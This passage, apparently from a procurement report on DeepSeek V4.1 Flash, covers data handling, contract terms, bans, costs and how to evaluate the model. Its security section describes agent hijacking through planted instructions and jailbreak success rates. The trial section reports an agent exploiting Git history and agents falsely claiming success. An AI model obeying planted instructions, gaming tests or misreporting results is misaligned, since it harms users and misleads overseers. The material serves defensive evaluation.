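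The evidence for these causes is stronger than the evidence for how much they change scores at any particular host. DeepSeek's benchmark results therefore apply to another host only if that host's settings are close to DeepSeek's. Before signing a contract, a buyer should ask the host which version of the weights it runs, what number format, context limit and default reasoning effort it uses, and whether it uses the approximate recomputation.

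## Security tests, data protection and legal restrictions

Data protection mostly depends on who runs the model, while security and bias depend largely on the weights. A company that sends a contract to DeepSeek's API puts it on servers in China, under DeepSeek's terms. The company can avoid this by running V4.1 Flash itself or choosing another host, but moving the model to a different server does not stop it from following an instruction hidden in the contract.

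### Where API data goes

DeepSeek (2026) states in its privacy policy that it collects, processes and stores personal data in China. It keeps a user's inputs for as long as the user has an account, and may keep data for other reasons, such as improving its services. It may also share data with public authorities, and with companies in its group for purposes that include model training.

The cache has a separate, shorter retention period. By default, DeepSeek caches every API request on disk. According to its caching guide, which predates V4.1 Flash, it usually clears an unused cache within a few hours to a few days. Clearing the cache doesn't necessarily delete the inputs themselves.

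DeepSeek's privacy policy doesn't cover what a company's customers type into a chat built on the API. Under DeepSeek's *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026), the company is the controller of that data, meaning the party legally responsible for how it is used. The company must tell its customers how it handles their data and have a legal basis for passing it to DeepSeek. Neither document sets a retention period for this data.

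IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question* explains that when Europeans use DeepSeek's own chatbot, their data goes directly to the Chinese company, with no European office in between. A European company that uses the API for its customers, however, collects the data in Europe and sends it to China, so the company itself would have to justify the transfer under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

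DeepSeek also tells users not to submit sensitive personal data, such as information about health, religion or immigration status. A hospital or benefits office could hardly submit real case files without breaking that rule.

### Whether DeepSeek trains on API data

Under its general terms of use, DeepSeek (2026) may use inputs and outputs to improve its services and technology, "to a minimal extent" and after removing identifying details. Users can opt out by turning off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting. The API terms contain neither permission to use inputs and outputs this way nor a promise not to train on them.

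The blogger cncsmonster compared the documents clause by clause in *Does DeepSeek Train on API Data?* and concluded that the question is open. By contrast, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud promise not to train on data from their paid APIs.

cncsmonster reads the permission as applying only to DeepSeek's website and app, but the general terms include APIs in their definition of the services. The API terms override them only where the two conflict, and silence isn't obviously a conflict. The permission may therefore cover API data as well. The opt-out is uncertain too. The API and the chat service share an account, but the terms don't say whether the setting affects API requests.

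A company should assume that DeepSeek may train on what it sends, unless DeepSeek promises otherwise in writing. Removing names protects individuals to some extent, but it does little to protect source code or a pricing formula.

An older US-English copy of the API terms is also online (DeepSeek, 2025), and it does not mention training either. It names two DeepSeek companies and their affiliates as the platform's owners, while the 2026 version names only one company. A customer should ask which version applies.

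### Liability and other contract terms

DeepSeek limits its liability to the fees the customer has used in the past 12 months. The company in the earlier example spends $387 a month on tokens, so it could recover at most $4,644, however much a data leak cost it. DeepSeek also excludes liability for leaks caused by hacking beyond its reasonable control. Chinese law governs the contract, and any lawsuit goes to a court where DeepSeek has its registered office. Changes to the terms take effect seven days after DeepSeek publishes them.

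A software firm might not expect two other clauses. One prohibits inputs that include material needing an export licence, which could rule out some engineering designs. The other lets DeepSeek end the contract and keep the unused balance if the firm advertises itself as DeepSeek's "strategic partner".

The general terms require a person to review any output used for a decision that significantly affects someone, such as a decision on credit, insurance or employment. This may be the most expensive clause for a bank, because the bank can't save money by checking only a sample. At the earlier estimate of $1 per review, checking 10,000 credit decisions would cost $10,000. The MIT licence has no such clause, although the law may still require a review.

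Some rivals offer more protective contracts. The terms for Claude in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* forbid Anthropic to train on customer content and include a data processing addendum, the kind of contract the GDPR requires when a supplier processes personal data on a company's behalf. DeepSeek's API terms don't include one, so a European company would have to negotiate it before sending personal data to DeepSeek.

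### Government bans

Aona AI, which sells tools for managing AI risk, says the United States, Italy, South Korea, Australia, Taiwan, India and several EU countries have banned government use of DeepSeek's service. It adds that a European Data Protection Board task force is reviewing the service.

This list is worth following up, but it isn't enough to show that any of these bans is in force in late 2026. Aona benefits when companies see DeepSeek as risky, and its claim that users can't opt out of training contradicts DeepSeek's general terms. "The United States" could refer to a federal law or to one agency's rule for its own staff. A public body needs the official text of each ban, with its date and scope.

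Aona describes the service as the chat site, the apps and the developer platform. A ban on these wouldn't necessarily cover the model weights. The table uses hypothetical rules to show how much a ban's coverage depends on its wording.

| What the rule forbids | DeepSeek's API | Weights on another host | Weights on the organisation's own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using DeepSeek's online services | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
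| Sending personal data to China | Forbidden for personal data | Allowed if the data stays outside China | Allowed if the data stays outside China |
| Buying products from DeepSeek | Forbidden | Unclear | Unclear, because the download is free |
| Using AI models developed in China | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A software firm that sells to governments should also check whether a rule applies to contractors. If it does, the firm might have to remove the model from a product it has already built.

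### Instructions hidden in documents

An agent reads emails, web pages and files that other people wrote. An attacker can plant an instruction in one of them, such as an instruction to send out the user's passwords, and the agent may follow it as if it came from the user. Security researchers call this agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection.

There is little direct evidence on how well V4.1 Flash resists attacks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports how well the model attacks software, but has no section on how well it withstands attacks. The main government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In early December, NIST's list of CAISI news included evaluations of V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, but not V4.1 Flash. CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro covered only capability and cost.

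The best-known figures come from September 2025 and concern much older models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on American frontier models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

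The ratio is alarming but hard to use because NIST's announcement doesn't give the underlying rates. A twelvefold difference could mean 12% against 1%, or 60% against 5%. The announcement also quotes the US Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", so confirmation from a tester with no stake in American AI would be valuable.

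*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) reports a later test that included DeepSeek V4. Each model worked as an agent in a simulated office with emails, calendar events and documents. CAISI tried four malicious tasks and, for each task and type of file, used whichever of 31 published attacks worked best against that model. It chose these attacks using a separate set of cases, as a real attacker might practise first. It also ran an automated search for new attacks tailored to each model.

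None of the published attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI judged it probably more robust than the other open-weight models in the test, which included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, but less robust than the closed American ones. The result suggests that DeepSeek was still behind in July, and that not all Chinese open-weight models share its weakness. The closed models had an advantage because they ran with their makers' extra safeguards, while the open ones had none added.

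A company can add its own defences. Wizwand's *Prompt Injection Attack Mitigation on Skill-Inject 139 sandboxes (full set)*, a page that collects published results, lists results for V4 Flash with two kinds of defence. Attacks succeeded in 2.9% of cases with one and 5% with the other, or about four and seven of the 139. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was 36% in the "vanilla" condition, presumably without a defence, and 7.2% with one of the defences. These figures need checking against the original study, but they suggest that the software around a model can affect security as much as the model itself.

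American models also have this weakness. CAISI reports that attackers hijacked each of 13 frontier models at least once in a public contest with more than 250,000 attempts. A company should therefore limit what any agent can do. For example, an agent that can read email but not send it can't email a customer list to a stranger, even if an attacker hijacks it.

The risk can go into the cost comparison. The expected monthly loss is

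L = n × a × p × D,

where n is the number of outside documents the agent reads, a the share that contain an attack, p the chance that an attack succeeds and D the damage from one success. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 documents a month, one of them contains an attack, and a success costs $50,000. A model that obeys 1% of attacks then has an expected loss of $500 a month, and one that obeys 12% has an expected loss of $6,000.

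These inputs are assumptions, but they show when security should decide the choice. At 10,000 of the earlier example tasks a month, V4.1 Flash saves about $21,600 on tokens compared with Claude Opus 5, which is more than an extra $5,500 in expected losses. It saves only about $50 compared with GPT-6 Luna, so if a buyer's own tests showed even a small difference in resistance to hijacking, that would matter more than the price.

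### Compliance with harmful requests

A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets around a model's refusals. In CAISI's 2025 tests with a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that V4 Pro refused every direct harmful request through DeepSeek's API, but that attacks succeeded in 98% to 100% of attempts.

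That test dates from May and CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment from July. DeepSeek has since replaced the weights of both V4 models, then released V4.1 Flash and updated it in October. The newer models may refuse more reliably, but buyers have no published evidence that they do.

Weak refusals matter most in a public chat, where a stranger may try to obtain dangerous or embarrassing answers under the company's name, and less in a coding tool that only employees can reach. On 13 November, DeepSeek added an optional safety check to the API, which reviews inputs and outputs and returns a refusal marker when it finds a risk. DeepSeek tells companies that serve the public to turn it on, but gives no figures for how much it catches. A company that hosts the weights itself has to supply its own filter.

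### Political bias

CAISI also asked the models about subjects that are politically sensitive in China, and DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, V3.1 did this in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

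The language of the question makes a large difference for at least one other Chinese model. In a later CAISI test with more questions, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese, much like R1-0528, but only 7% when asked in English. These percentages aren't comparable with V3.1's, because CAISI had changed the set of questions.

CAISI ran the 2025 tests on downloaded weights, so the bias it found came from the model itself. Moving V4.1 Flash to another host wouldn't remove any bias in its weights. This hardly matters for sorting invoices, but a foreign ministry that uses the model to draft briefings, or a school that uses it to teach history, should test it on its own subjects and in its own languages.

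### The security of generated code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that R1 can write less secure code when a programming task includes irrelevant political details. When R1 was told that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share of code with severe security flaws rose to 27.2%, almost 50% above the baseline.

That puts the baseline rate of severe flaws in R1's code at roughly 18% to 19%. This figure matters more to most software firms, since few of their prompts mention Tibet. R1 dates from January 2025 and was much worse at programming than V4.1 Flash, so both numbers may be different for the newer model. DeepSWE and similar benchmarks don't show whether its code is secure, because a program can pass every test of its behaviour and still be easy to break into. Like code from any model or junior developer,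 its code needs an automated security scan, then a human review of the parts that handle passwords, payments or personal data.

### What open weights change

The MIT licence permits commercial use, modification and resale, as long as the copyright notice stays with the files. A company should still read the licence file in its download, because ConductAtlas, which tracks legal documents, also lists a DeepSeek licence that restricts how people may use the model.

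A company can avoid DeepSeek's servers by running the weights elsewhere. DigitalOcean (2026), for instance, runs DeepSeek models on its own infrastructure and says it stores no agent inputs or outputs. Its statement predates V4.1 Flash, so a customer should confirm that it applies to this model. A company with its own copy of the weights can also run security tests on the exact version it will use.

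Inspecting the billions of numbers in the model's files doesn't reveal what DeepSeek trained it on, so a company worried about copyrighted training data can't settle the question by downloading the model. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which discusses earlier models, found no information on how DeepSeek collects data from the web.

A company that avoids DeepSeek's API by running V4.1 Flash at DeepInfra pays about $1,400 more a month for 10,000 runs of the example agent task than it would at DeepSeek's off-peak prices. GPT-6 Luna does the same task for about a quarter of DeepInfra's price, and OpenAI promises not to train on the data. If a company can use OpenAI's servers but not DeepSeek's, V4.1 Flash is therefore worth choosing only if its quality is higher.

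### Three kinds of buyer

The table shows what these findings could mean for a bank, a public body and an ordinary software firm.

| Finding | Bank | Public body | Software firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek stores API data in China and may train on it | Rules out customer data | Rules out case files | Rules out secrets and clients' confidential data |
| DeepSeek's liability is capped and Chinese law applies | May break the regulator's rules on suppliers | May break procurement rules | Acceptable for low-risk work |
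| Some governments may restrict the service or the model | Legal check in each country | Possible bar, even on its own servers | Legal check if it sells to governments |
| Earlier DeepSeek models were easy to hijack | Staff approve every payment | Agents get read-only access | Agents run in isolation, without live passwords |
| Earlier models gave harmful help under attack | Filter on customer chat | Filter on public chat | Filter on public products |
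| Earlier models repeated party narratives | Little effect | Extra testing for political or educational content | Little effect in most products |
| R1 often wrote insecure code | Scan and full review | Scan and full review | Scan, and review of sensitive parts |

A bank will probably have to rule out DeepSeek's API for customer data. It could host the model itself, but two rented B300s cost about $8,500 a month, so each task would be expensive if the workload were small. Having staff approve 2,000 payments a month at $1 each would add $2,000 a month.

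A public body should check the law first, because a ban on Chinese models would make any technical trial pointless. If the law forbids only DeepSeek's own service, using the model through a host in the body's own country may be acceptable.

The software firm has the easiest decision. It can use the API for open-source code or made-up test data, where a leak would do little harm, and keep clients' files off it. The firm needs separate accounts to enforce that split, and a rule that staff can follow without asking a lawyer. If it can't reliably tell which files are confidential, it should send all its files to another host and budget for that host's price.

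## Surveys and reports from users

Many companies that might buy V4.1 Flash would struggle to show that it had saved them money. In VentureBeat's July 2026 survey of 170 companies with more than 100 employees, only 47% rigorously tracked the cost and return of their AI computing. Even among those running AI in production at scale, the share was 56%, Franzen reported. When VentureBeat asked about inference memory, the GPU memory that a model uses while it answers (much of it for the KV cache), 12% said they had not yet addressed its limits, and another 7% didn't know it was a constraint.

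The respondents answered weeks before V4.1 Flash came out, so the survey is evidence about the buyers and not about the model.

### Who answered the survey

VentureBeat repeats the survey regularly. VentureBeat's *The AI compute gap* describes the 107 people who answered in June, and the July group was probably similar. Of the June respondents, 63% worked at organisations with 101 to 1,000 employees and 7% at organisations with more than 10,000. Technology and software was the largest industry, at 26%. Most had some influence over AI purchases, and 45% made the final decision.

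The respondents also chose to take part, so nobody can calculate a margin of error for the survey. For a random sample of 170 organisations, the margin on the 47% would be about 7.5 points. VentureBeat called the June results a "directional signal".

The next table compares three rounds of the survey. The September figures come from VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), which also covers consultants who serve such organisations. A dash means Franzen gave no figure.

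| | June | July | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 107 | 170 | 102 |
| Track rigorously | 44% | 47% | 22% |
| Have not addressed inference-memory limits, or don't know of them | 18% | 19% | 16% |
| Consider the price per million tokens when choosing a provider | 8% | – | 23% |

The share of companies that track rigorously fell by more than half between July and September. The drop is too large to be chance, but companies are unlikely to have stopped tracking within two months. A change in the question is a better explanation. In June, VentureBeat asked about cost and return together, and the answers add up to 109%, so some respondents must have picked more than one. In September, it asked only about return and allowed one answer, which could exclude companies that know exactly what they spend on AI but not what they gain from it.

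Even the 22% may be too high, because only ten of the 22 respondents who claimed rigorous tracking in September had a figure that their finance team had reviewed.

The result on inference memory matters less to most buyers, because DeepSeek manages the KV cache for companies that use its API. Low GPU use matters more to a company planning to run the weights itself. In June, 83 of the 100 respondents whose organisations operated GPUs said they used half of their capacity or less, and nearly half of the sample reported 25% or less. By the earlier estimate, a fully loaded B300 processes a million tokens for $0.0026. At a fifth of its capacity, the cost rises to $0.013, excluding staff and spare servers, which is the same as DeepSeek's off-peak price for that mix of tokens.

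The September survey also found that most respondents whose organisations ran open-weight models couldn't say whether any of those models came from a Chinese laboratory. This is a problem for companies subject to a ban on Chinese models.

### Pressure on budgets

Other surveys suggest why companies are looking at cheap models. McKinsey's *Burning through the AI budget* (2026) reports that 93% of respondents said in July that they had exceeded their AI budgets. EY (2026) reported the same month that most senior leaders in its US poll were reconsidering their approach because of token costs. Kelly (2026), in *‘AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise’*, covered a survey by Cloudera, a data software company, in which 89% of organisations had scaled back or redesigned AI plans for the same reason.

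All three firms sell products or advice to companies with this problem, so their exact percentages deserve some suspicion. McKinsey, for example, estimates that better management could cut AI costs by 20% to 30%. But the complaint itself is probably real, because it appears in three separate surveys.

*One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports VentureBeat's finding that 21% of enterprises couldn't halt a runaway agent's spending in real time. On DeepSeek's API, the prepaid balance at least sets a crude limit.

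Uber spent its whole AI budget for 2026 within months, according to an August *Fortune* report recounted in *意外！79%企业GPU利用率竟不足一半* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The company had encouraged its engineers to use AI as much as possible and ranked them by how much they used. Overspending like this gives a company reason to try a cheaper model, though the article doesn't mention a switch to DeepSeek.

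No named company appears to have published results from moving to V4.1 Flash that cover the task, volume, savings and problems. The model is only three months old, and some companies may prefer not to advertise that they use a Chinese model. For now, the detailed accounts come from individual developers.

### A month across a dozen projects

The fullest account is by a developer who blogs as Jono. *Why Isn't The Industry Freaking Out About DeepSeek 4.1 Flash?* (Jono, 7 October 2026) describes about a month of heavy use across a dozen projects, so it covers the launch version. In the middle of a session, Jono couldn't tell from the conversation, the work or the speed whether the model was DeepSeek or Claude Opus.

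Jono pays $10 a month for OpenCode Go, which makes the model "basically unlimited" for this kind of use. Sessions sometimes last most of a day, but the expected cost has rarely passed $1. That is plausible, since $1 pays for about 26 runs of the earlier 2-million-token example task at DeepSeek's off-peak prices.

Because of the low price, Jono also now uses the model for chores and exploratory tests of user interfaces that wouldn't have seemed worth the money before. A company's staff will probably do the same, so its bill may fall by less than the difference in price.

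For occasional critical tasks, Jono has Claude Opus 5.5 do a final code review, which catches "a few edge cases", and DeepSeek then fixes them. Jono attributes the catches more to a fresh look at the problem than to better quality. That could be right, but Jono doesn't mention giving the same code to a new DeepSeek session, which might have caught the same errors. Jono also doesn't say how many reviews there were or how serious the errors were.

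Failing to notice a difference is weak evidence that there is none. In DeepSeek's own experiment, the launch version scored 65.5 on DeepSWE in OpenCode, against 74.0 for Claude Opus 5 in the launch table. If success rates on Jono's projects differed by the same amount, Jono would have had to count successes and failures on about 450 tasks with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The post has no such count. It does show that any gap was too small to bother an experienced user in daily work, which may be enough for many software teams.

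Jono also tells people who want to save money not to host the model themselves, because they will "never recoup the costs". The break-even figures for rented GPUs support this for most companies, though perhaps not for the heaviest users.

### Sharing the work with a dearer model

In *Deepseek V4 Flash*, a post about V4.1 Flash's predecessor, another developer describes having an expensive model such as GPT-5.5 write the plan and a cheap one carry it out. After replacing GPT-5.4 mini with V4 Flash for the second step, the developer noticed no difference except that the work seemed faster and better. The developer had tried V4 Flash partly because it had the most generous limits in the OpenCode Go plan.

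Both developers used the cheap model for the bulk of the work and paid for a stronger one where a mistake would cost most. The arithmetic favours this arrangement. Suppose a final review reads 50,000 new tokens and writes 2,000. At Claude Opus 5's prices, it costs

0.05 × $5 + 0.002 × $25 = $0.30.

Reviewing the example task costs about $0.30, nearly eight times the $0.039 that the task costs on V4.1 Flash at off-peak rates. Together they still cost only $0.34, compared with $2.20 if Opus 5 did all the work. If only one task in ten gets a review, the average cost per task falls to $0.07.

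### The missing complaints

Equally detailed reports from people who tried V4.1 Flash and stopped using it are hard to find. The closest evidence is that DeepSeek kept V4 Pro because of user demand, which suggests that some customers weren't ready to move to the new model.

The shortage of complaints is weak evidence that users are satisfied. Someone who drops a cheap model after an afternoon has lost perhaps a dollar and has little reason to write about it, while a developer who has just cut a large bill has more reason to. Jono's post drew readers from the forum Hacker News because its claim was surprising.

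### Usage on OpenRouter

OpenRouter gives customers access to many models through one API and passes each request to one of several hosts. It publishes how many tokens each model handles, so its figures include people who never write about their experience. In late November, its page on the launch version, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, listed these five as the public apps that sent the most traffic. The last column gives scores from DeepSeek's harness experiment for the apps it also tested.

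| App | What it is | Tokens (trillions) | DeepSWE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | General agent that runs continuously and remembers past sessions | 10.3 | Not tested |
| Claude Code | Anthropic's coding harness | 4.83 | 69.8 |
| Pi | Coding harness | 3.59 | 66.2 |
| DeepSeek Harness | DeepSeek's own harness | 2.38 | 67.6 to 72.6, depending on mode |
| Proto Agent | Personal agent for businesses | 1.97 | Not tested |

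More than half of these tokens came through Hermes Agent and Proto Agent, which DeepSeek didn't include in its experiment. mini-SWE, the harness with the best DeepSWE score, isn't among the five, so few of these users seem to share the set-up that produced DeepSeek's headline coding result.

These large numbers are a poor guide to quality, mainly because tokens are so cheap on this model. For the mix of tokens in the example task, a given budget buys 57 times as many on V4.1 Flash off-peak as on Claude Opus 5. The 10.3 trillion tokens from Hermes Agent would cost only about $200,000. A model can therefore lead a ranking by tokens while receiving a tiny share of customer spending.

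Token counts are also a poor measure of the number of users. An agent's request uses about 15 times as many tokens as a person's, according to *DeepSeek V4 Is Earning Agentic Token Share* (2026). The Hermes Agent total equals about 5 million runs of the example task, which could have come from 5 million people running it once or 5,000 agents running it a thousand times each. Longer responses also raise a model's ranking, and V4.1 Flash writes more than most models.

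Free offers inflate the totals further. TechNode reported that V4.1 Flash's predecessor, V4 Flash, processed 8 trillion tokens on OpenCode on 1 August, 5 trillion of them from free trials. V4 Flash also led OpenRouter's ranking that week, with 7.22 trillion tokens.

Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth*, investor research from before the launch, put Chinese models at more than half of OpenRouter's usage, up from about 2% in mid-2025. Sacra concluded that developers were buying "enough quality for each task", which seems fair. Heavy paid use shows that many customers find these models good enough to keep paying for, but the figures don't show how often the models fail or which tasks customers give to something better.

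Several of the 29 hosts listed on OpenRouter were offering discounts of 30% or more in late November. DeepInfra's discounted price for cached input was $0.0042 per million tokens, compared with the $0.06 used earlier in this report. The discounted rates reduce the cost of the example task at DeepInfra from $0.180 to $0.035, which is less than DeepSeek charges off-peak. A company that ruled out hosts other than DeepSeek because of their cached prices has reason to check them again.

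### Comparing users' accounts with benchmarks

Artificial Analysis found the launch version less capable overall than several more expensive models, while Jono found it as good as Opus. Both findings can be right, because most of a developer's daily tasks are easier than those that benchmark makers choose. Jono also praised it only for software work. Among the Vals AI results that OpenRouter lists, the model scored 84.7% on one test of building applications but 26.6% on a test of tax work.

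Users also tend to leave out the settings they used. Neither developer reported the reasoning effort, although it can matter more than the choice of model. With reasoning turned off, the launch version scored 55% on Artificial Analysis's test of reasoning over long texts, compared with 84% at maximum effort. Two people could reach opposite conclusions about V4.1 Flash because their software had different defaults.

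Users' accounts are most useful for finding faults outside the model. For example, one developer's OpenAI bill rose because their own program put changing text at the top of each prompt. No benchmark of the model would have found that fault.

Unreliable hosts are another problem that users meet and benchmark scores rarely reflect. Over one day in late November, OpenRouter put the availability of V4.1 Flash at 98.29% without its automatic switching between hosts. That sounds high, but an agent makes many requests. If failures were independent, the chance that a 20-request run met at least one would be

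1 − 0.9829^20 ≈ 29%.

Failures usually come in clusters, so fewer runs would be affected in practice. With switching, availability rose to 99.85%, which lowers the figure to 3%. The new host normally won't have the agent's cache, so it will charge the full input price for the next request. For short interruptions, it may be cheaper for the harness to wait a few seconds and retry the same host.

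## How to run a trial on one's own tasks

A company can settle many of the remaining doubts about V4.1 Flash by testing it on work that its staff or current model has already done. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this kind at Verint, whose question-answering service handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint started with eleven candidates to replace Claude 3 Haiku and immediately ruled out two because they couldn't keep to the XML format that the product requires. The main winner, Qwen3-32B, was in the lowest price tier and gave more correct answers than the old model on both test sets.

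### Setting up the trial

1. Draw tasks at random from the past few months of real work, and remove anything that must not reach the host.
2. Use about a fifth of them to adjust prompts and find faults. Hold the rest back for the final comparison.
3. Write down what counts as an acceptable result, and how much worse a cheaper model may be.
4. Fix the harness version, reasoning effort and output limit, and run the compatibility checks.
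5. Give the same tasks to the current model, V4.1 Flash and one other low-cost model, such as GPT-6 Luna, in the company's own harness.
6. For each run, log the tokens of each kind, the cached share, the time taken, any errors and the minutes a person spends correcting the result.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. These are good for finding faults, but almost any replacement will look better than the current model on tasks that the current model failed. The final comparison between models therefore needs a random sample of tasks.

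Anthropic also recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Reaching that agreement takes work. Verint's three assessors disagreed about an answer that left one item out of a list of benefits. They first tried to judge whether the omission would harm the user, but too many cases were unclear, so they settled on a simpler rule: if the question asks for a list, an answer that misses any item is wrong.

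Someone should also confirm that each task has an acceptable answer and that the grading accepts it. OpenAI audited the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned. A company's first draft of its own tasks is unlikely to be much better.

Every run needs a fresh copy of the files and databases. Anthropic has seen Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the Git history from earlier attempts. Each model should get the same limited time for prompt changes, perhaps half a day. At Verint, none of the rewritten prompts tested on one finalist clearly beat the original on both test sets.

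Repeated runs can lead a company to underestimate the cost of V4.1 Flash, because a task's documents may already be in the cache on the second run. The first run gives a better cost estimate, as long as the company sends the tasks at about the pace of its normal traffic.

### How many tasks it takes

Suppose V4.1 Flash completes 75% of 200 tasks. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) ≈ 6 points,

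so the true rate could easily be 69% or 81%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for planning a comparison of two models. In simplified form, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ².

Here δ is the smallest difference the company wants to detect, and v measures how much chance affects each comparison. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning it would detect a real difference of size δ four times out of five.

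If each model gets different tasks and succeeds on about 75%, v is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375, and detecting a 3-point difference takes about 3,270 tasks per model. If both models do the same tasks, neither can get an easier set by luck, and only tasks where one succeeds and the other fails affect the result. If that happens on 15% of tasks, v is about 0.15 and the trial needs about 1,300 tasks.

With 50 tasks and the same 15% disagreement, a company could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more. A small set is still useful for finding a broken tool or a missing field. AI Evals FAQ's *How many examples do I need for an eval?* says purpose-built sets often grow to 100 or more examples, depending on how many workflows and known failures they have to cover.

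These numbers apply to independent tasks. A company learns less from twenty questions about one contract than from twenty questions about different contracts. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. A free Python library, *evalci* (2026), handles both paired comparisons and groups of related tasks.

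Whether to repeat runs depends mostly on the cost of grading. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on 80% of the problems. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the margin of error by only 14% for the typical model. Zhou and colleagues recommend running each task two or three times in a pilot, then spending the rest of the budget on new tasks.

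Their formula for the best number of runs per task is

R = √(ratio × cost of a new task / cost of a run),

where the ratio compares the variation between runs with the variation between tasks. It was about 0.34 for the typical model. If preparing a task takes five minutes of staff time ($5) and a run costs $0.04 with automatic grading, R is about 6.5. If a person spends three minutes grading each run, R falls below one, so a single run of more tasks is the better buy.

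This calculation is for one model's score. Repeating runs helps more when two models do the same tasks, because the comparison removes differences in task difficulty but not the random variation between runs. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one run to ten cut the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

### Testing that the cheaper model is no worse

A company that wants to save money should test whether the cheaper model is worse by more than a margin it can accept. A trial with ten tasks would almost never find a significant difference, so failing to find one doesn't show that the two models are equally good.

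The margin can be the break-even gap from the price comparison, which is the saving per task divided by the cost of a failure. If each task saves $0.40 and each failure costs $8, the margin is 5 percentage points.

Let a be the number of tasks that only the current model completes, b the number that only the cheaper model completes and n the number of tasks. Then

difference = (b − a) / n

standard error = √(a + b − (b − a)² / n) / n

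lower limit = difference − 1.645 × standard error.

The cheaper model passes if the lower limit is above −5 points. Using 1.645 gives 95% confidence in one direction, which is enough because the company doesn't need to show that the cheaper model is better.

| What the company wants to establish | Tasks, if the models disagree on 15% |
|---|---|
| A 10-point difference | 120 |
| A 5-point difference | 470 |
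| A 3-point difference | 1,300 |
| No more than 5 points worse | 370 |
| No more than 3 points worse | 1,030 |

The last two rows assume the models are equally good. If the cheaper one is really 1.5 points worse, showing that it is within the 5-point margin takes about 760 tasks. The company must choose the margin before it sees any results, because otherwise it could pick one that the cheaper model happens to meet.

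### Grading the results

Where possible, a program should check the outcome directly, for example by looking for the refund in the database, because an agent's closing message is poor evidence of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined thousands of agent runs and found that in some kinds of customer-service work, the agent claimed success in 45% to 48% of the runs it had failed.

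Automatic tests can also be too lenient. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed code changes written by agents. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the benchmark's tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their own decisions.

The maintainers were inconsistent, approving only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of legal reasoning in German, the highest and lowest marks for the same answer differed by an average of 23.9 raw points. A company should therefore hide from graders which model produced each result, and have two people grade some of the same results to measure how often they disagree.

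Grading with another language model is cheap, and some studies find that it works well. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a model grader with a detailed list of criteria agreed with a person on 96% of decisions. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the grader had the official answer to each legal question and agreed with people 88% of the time. It accepted 3% of the wrong answers and rejected 15% of the right ones.

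A model grader can agree with a person on most results and still miss many of the failures the person found. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example with 100 results. The person and the grader both pass 85 and both fail five. Of the other ten, the person fails five and the grader fails the other five. They agree on 90% of the results, but the grader catches only five of the ten that the person failed.

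At Verint, the best model grader marked an estimated 10% of wrong answers as correct on a public test set and 37.5% on the company's own documents. A widely used off-the-shelf grader marked 69% as correct on those documents. These rates are rough because the samples of wrong answers were small, but Verint could not have guessed the rates on its own documents from the public set.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out a way to adjust for such errors, using a sample that people have also graded:

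true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is the share of good results that the grader accepts, and specificity is the share of bad results that it rejects. If a model succeeds on 75% of tasks, a grader with 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity accepts 77.5% of its results, and the formula corrects this rate to 75%.

The adjustment can create a false difference between two models that fail in different ways. Suppose a second model also succeeds on 75% of tasks, but its mistakes are more plausible and the grader rejects only 45% of them. Its judged success rate is 81.25%. Adjusting this with the grader's error rates on the first model gives 82.5%, so the second model appears 7.5 points better even though the two are equal.

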